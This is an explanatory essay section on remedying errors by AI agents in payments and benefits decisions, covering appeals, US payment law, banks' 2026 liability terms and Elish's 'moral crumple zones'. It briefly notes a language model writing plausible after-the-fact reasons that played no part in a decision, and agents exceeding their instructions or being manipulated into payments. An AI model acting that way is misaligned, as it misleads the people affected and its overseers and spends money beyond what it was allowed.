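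A person who discovers a mistaken payment should call the bank immediately, before working out whose fault it was. The bank can ask the recipient's bank to freeze whatever money is left, but after an hour's delay there may be none. The office should therefore write down in advance whom to call at night and who has the authority to request a recall.

Reversals need approval too. After 1,217 duplicate payments, an agent could quickly prepare 1,217 demands for repayment. If 1% were wrong, about 12 suppliers would receive a demand for money they did not owe.

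### Putting a decision about a person right

The recipient of a duplicate payment often knows that something is wrong, but someone who wrongly loses food benefits may know only that the money has stopped. That person needs notice of the decision before it takes effect. US federal rules for SNAP generally require at least ten days' notice before a state reduces or ends a household's benefits.

She also needs reasons specific enough to check. "Your income is over the limit" gives her nothing to dispute, but "We counted $2,100 for March, including $700 marked 'back pay' on your payslip" lets her find the error in a minute. These figures should come from the calculation that produced the decision, because a language model that writes an explanation afterwards may give a plausible reason that played no part in the result.

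An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can change the result. That person should not have approved the original decision and should check the payslips rather than rely on the agent's summary. Nick van Terheyden's appeal succeeded only when it reached a doctor outside Cigna. An appeal officer should also be able to report a faulty rule to somebody who must investigate it, because correcting one woman's income does not help the next claimant who receives back pay.

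A correct decision on appeal may come too late for somebody who has had no income for two months. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. Under the SNAP rules, a household that asks for a hearing within the notice period can usually keep its existing benefits until the decision, but has to repay them if it loses. If the benefit is $250 a month and the appeal takes two months, continuing to pay puts at most $500 of the agency's money at risk, while stopping payment leaves a household that was right without $500 of food during the appeal.

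A new applicant has no existing benefit to continue, so she depends on a fast decision or an emergency payment. Someone who disputes a debt needs the agency to pause deductions, penalties and debt collection until it decides the case.

### Why appeals find only some errors

Few people appeal, as Cigna's estimate of 5% suggested. The health research group KFF found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise treatment under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. Insurers fully or partly overturned about 82% of the refusals that people appealed.

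Of every 100 refusals, about 12 were appealed and 10 were corrected. These figures don't show how many of the other 88 were wrong. The share was probably lower than the 82% found on appeal, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But if even a quarter were wrong, that would be 22 errors, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected.

People may fail to appeal because they assume that the computer is right, miss the deadline, or can't face the forms while they are ill or short of money. Others decide that a small sum isn't worth the effort. Appeals also rarely reveal overpayments, because hardly anyone appeals against a benefit that is too high.

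A low appeal rate is weak evidence that decisions are good. An agency should re-check a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested, and treat each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. In 2017 members of an Australian tribunal began to reject Robodebt debts based only on income averaging. The department did not challenge those rulings, but it continued the scheme for two more years. People in the same position who had not appealed kept paying.

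### Who bears the loss under US payment law

When an AI agent sends money to the wrong place, the first legal question is whether the customer authorised the payment. According to Goodwin, this question is largely settled between a customer and a bank. A customer who gives login details to another person or an AI agent is responsible for what follows, unless the customer had already told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures.

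Whether a payment made by an AI agent counts as authorised depends on the type of payment. Regulation E, the federal rule for electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer supplied the login details, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, counts a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That probably includes an agent that exceeds its limits, though the cardholder can still dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed.

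Wires and business payments come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form. A bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment, even if it was unauthorised. The procedure does not have to detect mistakes. Wells Fargo's agreement states that its procedure verifies who sent an order and is not meant to find errors in it. Citibank treats a wire request made with the customer's login details as authorised. A company that gives an AI agent its bank login should therefore expect to bear the loss from the agent's mistaken payments.

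The law is less clear on when the customer can recover the money from the company that provides the agent. No statute settles this, so courts would have to consider what the customer asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the customer set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer could argue that they never authorised a ticket nobody can use. To reduce such disputes, Goodwin advises providers to record exactly what the customer reviewed and to ask for confirmation of unusual payments.

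### The banks' warnings of autumn 2026

As customers began to use AI agents for shopping and banking, a coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). A month later, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that major US banks had detected agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts. In many cases, the customers had handed over their passwords.

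Wells Fargo changed its terms on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is firmer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new section under which the bank deems an agent's instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank will not review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must be able to prove it, and remains responsible until the bank has been told.

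Other banks took similar steps, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. Citibank revised its terms to treat agents' transactions as approved by the customer, and Bank of America warned customers not to give AI systems their login details. JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that used customers' logins, and PNC restricted payments by unauthorised agents.

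These terms can't remove consumers' legal rights, and the Wells Fargo section applies "subject to applicable law". If Goodwin is right, the terms mostly state what was already the case. But businesses lack many consumer protections, including Regulation E's limits on liability for unauthorised transfers. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

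Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, wants AI developers to be directly responsible for such errors. Banks would benefit from this, but his argument has some merit because neither the bank nor the customer can fix a model.

In the UK, when a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending a payment, the sending bank must usually refund up to £85,000 and split the cost equally with the receiving bank. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud through AI agents in a similar way. In the meantime, the law firm recommends that financial firms negotiate contracts that share the risk with the agents' developers. The UK refund rule was not written for mistakes an agent makes when no fraud is involved.

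### Elish and the nearest human

Within an organisation, people tend to blame whoever clicked "approve". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this happens often with automated systems. Her term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. It describes how the person nearest to a failure takes the blame and so protects the system, despite having had little control over it.

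One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A light in the control room had made a valve appear closed when it was stuck open. The operators made mistakes partly because of instruments that somebody else had designed.

An approval log can make an error look like the fault of the approving officer alone. It records that a named officer approved a refusal at 3:42 p.m., but not that she had 45 seconds to review it, that the screen left out the payslips, or that her manager had complained about her pace. If the agency disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next officer will probably approve the same kind of refusal.

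Elish's argument does not excuse every approver. Someone who had the time, evidence and authority to stop a payment, but approved it without reading it, did control the outcome. Removing all personal responsibility could also make people less careful. In the monitoring experiment described earlier, partners found more failures when they expected feedback on their own performance. But approvers who are told they are responsible still need the means to catch an error.

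A fairer allocation would start from what each party could control.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| **Approver** | The decision, given enough time and evidence | Skipping a required check, such as the call to a supplier |
| **Organisation** | Workload, screens, payment limits and the agent's access | Errors the approver had no fair chance to catch |
| **Vendor** | The model and its updates | Faults that break its promises, and known faults it did not disclose |
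| **Customer who uses an agent** | The instructions and access the agent gets | Instructions that the agent followed correctly |

To apply this, an investigator needs more than the approver's name, because without other records they may be able to prove only that the person clicked to approve. The log should also preserve what the screen showed, how many cases the approver had that day, which version of the model prepared the proposal and whether anyone had reported the fault before.

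Fairness also depends on who can pay. An approver on $48 an hour earns about $92,000 a year and could not repay a $2 million error. If the vendor's contract limits its liability to one year's fees of $60,000, the organisation will bear at least $1.94 million, whatever the cause. The organisation should check for such a limit before signing, when it can still negotiate a higher one, buy insurance or lower the amount the agent can propose.

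The person harmed shouldn't have to wait while the organisations involved argue over responsibility. A benefits agency can restore a woman's food benefits on the day it finds the error and settle with its vendor later. Organisations that buy AI agents remain answerable for using them. Freshfields notes that senior managers in UK financial firms are responsible for the risks in their areas even if the firm did not develop the agent. However, a parliamentary committee has asked the financial regulator to explain what it expects of these managers.
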